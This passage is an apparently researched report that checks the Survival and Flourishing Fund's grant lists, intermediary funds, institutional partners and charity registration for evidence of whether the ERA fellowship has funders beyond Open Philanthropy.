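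SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, organises their evaluation and recommends grants, which the donors then make.

### How SFF reaches its recommendations

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Its evaluators, known as Recommenders, each state how much every additional dollar to an applicant would be worth. For example, a Recommender might think that the first $100,000 for a fellowship would do a lot of good, because the programme could not run without it, and that the next $100,000 would do much less.

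An algorithm then takes the evaluators in turn and distributes money by each one's priorities, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained when it announced its late 2023 grants. As an applicant receives more, an additional dollar to it usually becomes less valuable, until a dollar to another applicant is worth more. The evaluators discuss the results and revise their figures until the last meeting. The donor separately states how valuable it is to defer to each evaluator, and can adjust the final amounts.

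Because every evaluator gets a turn, an applicant needs one enthusiastic evaluator more than it needs majority support. In 2024 and 2025, SFF had a main panel of six evaluators and two specialist panels of three, one on fairness and one on freedom, and added their recommendations together. In 2025, for example, the freedom panel recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, while the main panel recommended only $12,000.

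Some applicants get early payments, which SFF calls speculation grants, before the evaluators have finished. If the evaluators recommend a larger amount, SFF deducts the speculation grant from it. If they recommend less, the applicant keeps the speculation grant and gets nothing more. In 2024 a laboratory at the Australian National University had a speculation grant of $480,000, although the evaluators later recommended only $32,000.

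In 2025 SFF added matching pledges, under which the donor pays only if the applicant raises money elsewhere. These pledges made up about $9.7 million, or 28%, of that year's recommendations. PIBBSS had to raise $994,000 from others by the end of June 2026 to claim the full $994,000 pledged to it. It had already received the other $20,000 of its recommendation as a speculation grant.

### What the lists show

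The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists 80 entries totaling $19.01 million, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 totaling $34.33 million. ERA does not appear in either list under its current name or as the Existential Risk Alliance.

Several comparable programmes are. MATS, the larger programme for AI safety researchers, is on both lists.

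| Programme | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $639,000 | $289,000 | not listed |
| PIBBSS | not listed | $1,014,000, mostly a matching pledge | $564,000, mostly a matching pledge |
| AI Safety Camp | not listed | $200,000, over half a matching pledge | $255,000, partly a matching pledge |
| University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory | not listed | not listed | $329,000 |
| ERA | not listed | not listed | not listed |

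The Chicago laboratory probably hosts the summer fellowship that ERA recommended to non-AI applicants in 2024. It also received $380,000 in SFF's first round of 2023.

Each of these programmes is missing from at least one year's list, so a single absence is weak evidence of what SFF's evaluators think of a programme. ERA, however, is missing from every list. The lists from 2022 and 2023, when the fellowship still covered all existential risks, include no grant to ERA or CERI. The late-2023 list also includes awards from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme funded largely by Tallinn, but none to ERA.

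SFF lists some grants separately under its Initiative Committee. These listings are available only for 2024, and the grants range from a $16,000 scholarship supplement for one researcher to $4 million for Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. None of them went to ERA.

SFF lists both the project it funds and the charity that receives the money on the project's behalf, so a grant to ERA through Rethink Priorities would still be listed with ERA's name. In 2024 Rethink Priorities received SFF grants for four outside projects, including Apollo Research and Epoch AI, but none for ERA.

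Two SFF entries are easy to mistake for grants to ERA. In 2024 SFF recommended $280,000 for general support of the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, a university research programme, with the University of Cambridge as the receiving charity. In 2026 the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, whose name refers to Cambridge, Massachusetts, received $496,000.

The 2026 main round was by far the largest, with about $63.64 million in expected grants. It also had a second major donor, Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. An SFF grant from 2026 onward is therefore no longer clear evidence that ERA has a donor independent of its existing one.

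### How much the absence proves

SFF says that its announcements contain "most" of the final recommendations and that others may appear later, but there is probably only a small chance that a grant to ERA is missing from them. The amounts on the 2024 list add up to $19.01 million and those on the 2025 list to about $34.33 million, which match the announced totals. SFF's running list of grants, which it has kept updating, has no extra recipients for either round. An unlisted grant to ERA is possible only if SFF left it out of the totals as well.

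The lists are much less informative about applications, because SFF publishes only the successful ones. ERA may have applied and failed, or it may never have applied, perhaps because it was content with the funding it had. Evaluators who estimate the value of the next dollar have some reason to favour applicants without a large grant from another funder, and ERA had one in both years. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, SFF also publishes separate lists of organisations that could use more money. ERA's name on one of those would suggest that it had applied, but would not show that anyone had funded it.

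The evaluators had probably heard of ERA, since one member of the main panel in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme in Cambridge.

There are other gaps. Donors in the S-Process can also make grants outside it. Tallinn did so in 2023, when he gave $1 million to a group at MIT before the round had ended, though SFF did report that grant. SFF also planned three themed rounds for 2026 besides the main one, and their results may not be on the list yet.

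An SFF grant would probably not have replaced Open Philanthropy's support. SFF's average recommendation was about $240,000 in 2024 and $390,000 in 2025. Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant to ERA, about $768,000 as revised, was larger than all but three of SFF's recommendations that year. Its 2025 grant, about $2.3 million, was larger than any of SFF's that year. At the summer 2024 cost per fellow, an average SFF grant from that year would have paid for seven to nine fellows.

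### Funds that pass money on

Tallinn's money could also have reached ERA indirectly, because SFF supports several organisations that make or arrange grants themselves.

| Organisation | What it does | Support on SFF's list |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Makes grants to people and projects, mainly on existential risk | $2,092,000 in 2021; $692,000 in 2023 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | Supports projects that help effective altruism grow | $699,000 in 2021 |
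| Longview Philanthropy | Advises large donors and makes grants | $150,000 in 2022; $1,222,000 in 2024 |
| Manifund | Runs a website where donors fund projects | $90,000 in 2024 |

SFF's list names only the organizations that SFF funded directly. If the Long-Term Future Fund had passed some of that money on to ERA, only the fund's own records would show it. The same is true of the other three, so ERA's absence from SFF's list does not rule out a grant from any of them. SFF's support does not make such a grant likely either, since general support for Longview or Manifund may just pay for staff.

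The EA Infrastructure Fund paid for the fellowship's first summer and is the only one of the four with a known connection to it. Its policy on organisations funded by Open Philanthropy makes a later grant less likely.

The EA Forum page on ERA lists only Open Philanthropy as a funder. It omits the EA Infrastructure Fund's grant for the first summer, so it could be missing other small grants too.

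### Partners and donors

ERA says it works "in partnership with" the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. This does not show that either organisation, or any of the other Cambridge groups ERA had named in 2024, gave it money. Research centres can also contribute mentors, speakers or a room, and ERA has not said what these partners provide.

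Some of them depend on outside donors themselves. SFF recommended $311,000 for the Oxford initiative in 2025, and in 2021 it recommended $1 million for David Krueger's research group and $145,000 for CSER. These grants were for the groups' own general support, so it would be odd for a group to spend that money on someone else's fellowship, though a centre might cover the cost of a joint event.

Shared staff are also weak evidence of funding. ERA's hardware strategy lead, Yannick Mühlhäuser, is also an affiliate of the Oxford initiative and a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that has given money through SFF's rounds. There is no sign of a donation through these ties, though they are a plausible route to one.

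More recently, ERA has described itself as partnering with "universities, research institutes, governments and frontier AI organisations". Applicants to its governance track would presumably want to know if a company that builds advanced AI were paying for the fellowship, but ERA says only that the partnerships connect expertise and help research to have an effect.

Partners' help may still have lowered ERA's costs. In its autumn 2025 advertisements, ERA said its mentors came from organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and Google DeepMind. If their employers paid for the time they spent with fellows, that contribution would not appear in a list of grants. ERA also said it had co-organised an AI security forum in Las Vegas in 2025. Open Philanthropy's description of its 2025 grant mentions only a conference on technical AI governance, so someone else may have paid for the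 Las Vegas event, most likely a co-organiser.

In the same advertisements, ERA listed fundraising and grant-writing experience as an advantage for a programme manager. By June 2026, it wanted a director of operations who could match its budgets to its "fundraising and growth plans".

### ERA's legal form and accounts

Comparing ERA's total income with Open Philanthropy's grants would be the best way to find out whether ERA has other donors. Whether this is possible depends on ERA's legal form.

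Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* gives a combined figure of $19.7 million in direct costs for 15 projects up to the end of 2025, so it doesn't show how much funding ERA received in the years when Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor. It also says that fees for new projects typically start at 14%, which would be about £263,000 on a grant the size of ERA's in 2025. ERA therefore had a good financial reason to become independent as its grants grew.

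It now seems to have done so. ERA's June 2026 advertisement on the recruitment site CharityJob gives its organisation type as "Registered Charity". The new director would prepare papers for ERA's board, ensure it complied with charity law and manage its sponsor licence, the Home Office permission that employers need to hire most workers from abroad. Rethink Priorities handles visas for the projects it sponsors, so the fact that ERA has its own licence suggests that it is now the legal employer.

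Other documents are less clear. ERA's *Privacy & Data Protection Policy* refers to "ERA Directors" and to checks on donors, which fits an independent organisation. But it also gives "making grants" as an example of ERA's charitable activities, which suggests that ERA adapted the text from another organisation's policy. In autumn 2025 ERA called itself a non-profit, which could describe either a sponsored project or a charity. Open Philanthropy named only ERA as the recipient of the 2024 grant, but such notices may omit a sponsor. It is therefore unclear when ERA became independent, or whose accounts contain the 2024 and 2025 grants.

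A web search turns up no charity number, register entry or accounts for ERA. It may still be a charity, since it could have registered under a name it rarely uses. Only a direct search of the Charity Commission's register of charities in England and Wales and the Companies House register of companies would settle the matter.

If ERA is a registered charity, its accounts should eventually be public. A charity of its size has to file them within ten months of the end of its financial year, but if ERA registered only recently, its first accounts may not be due until 2027 or later. They would show its total income, and an amount well above the known grants would confirm that it had other sources of income. Those sources might not be named in the accounts. Charities must report separately any money given for a particular purpose, and many name the donor, but they don't have to.
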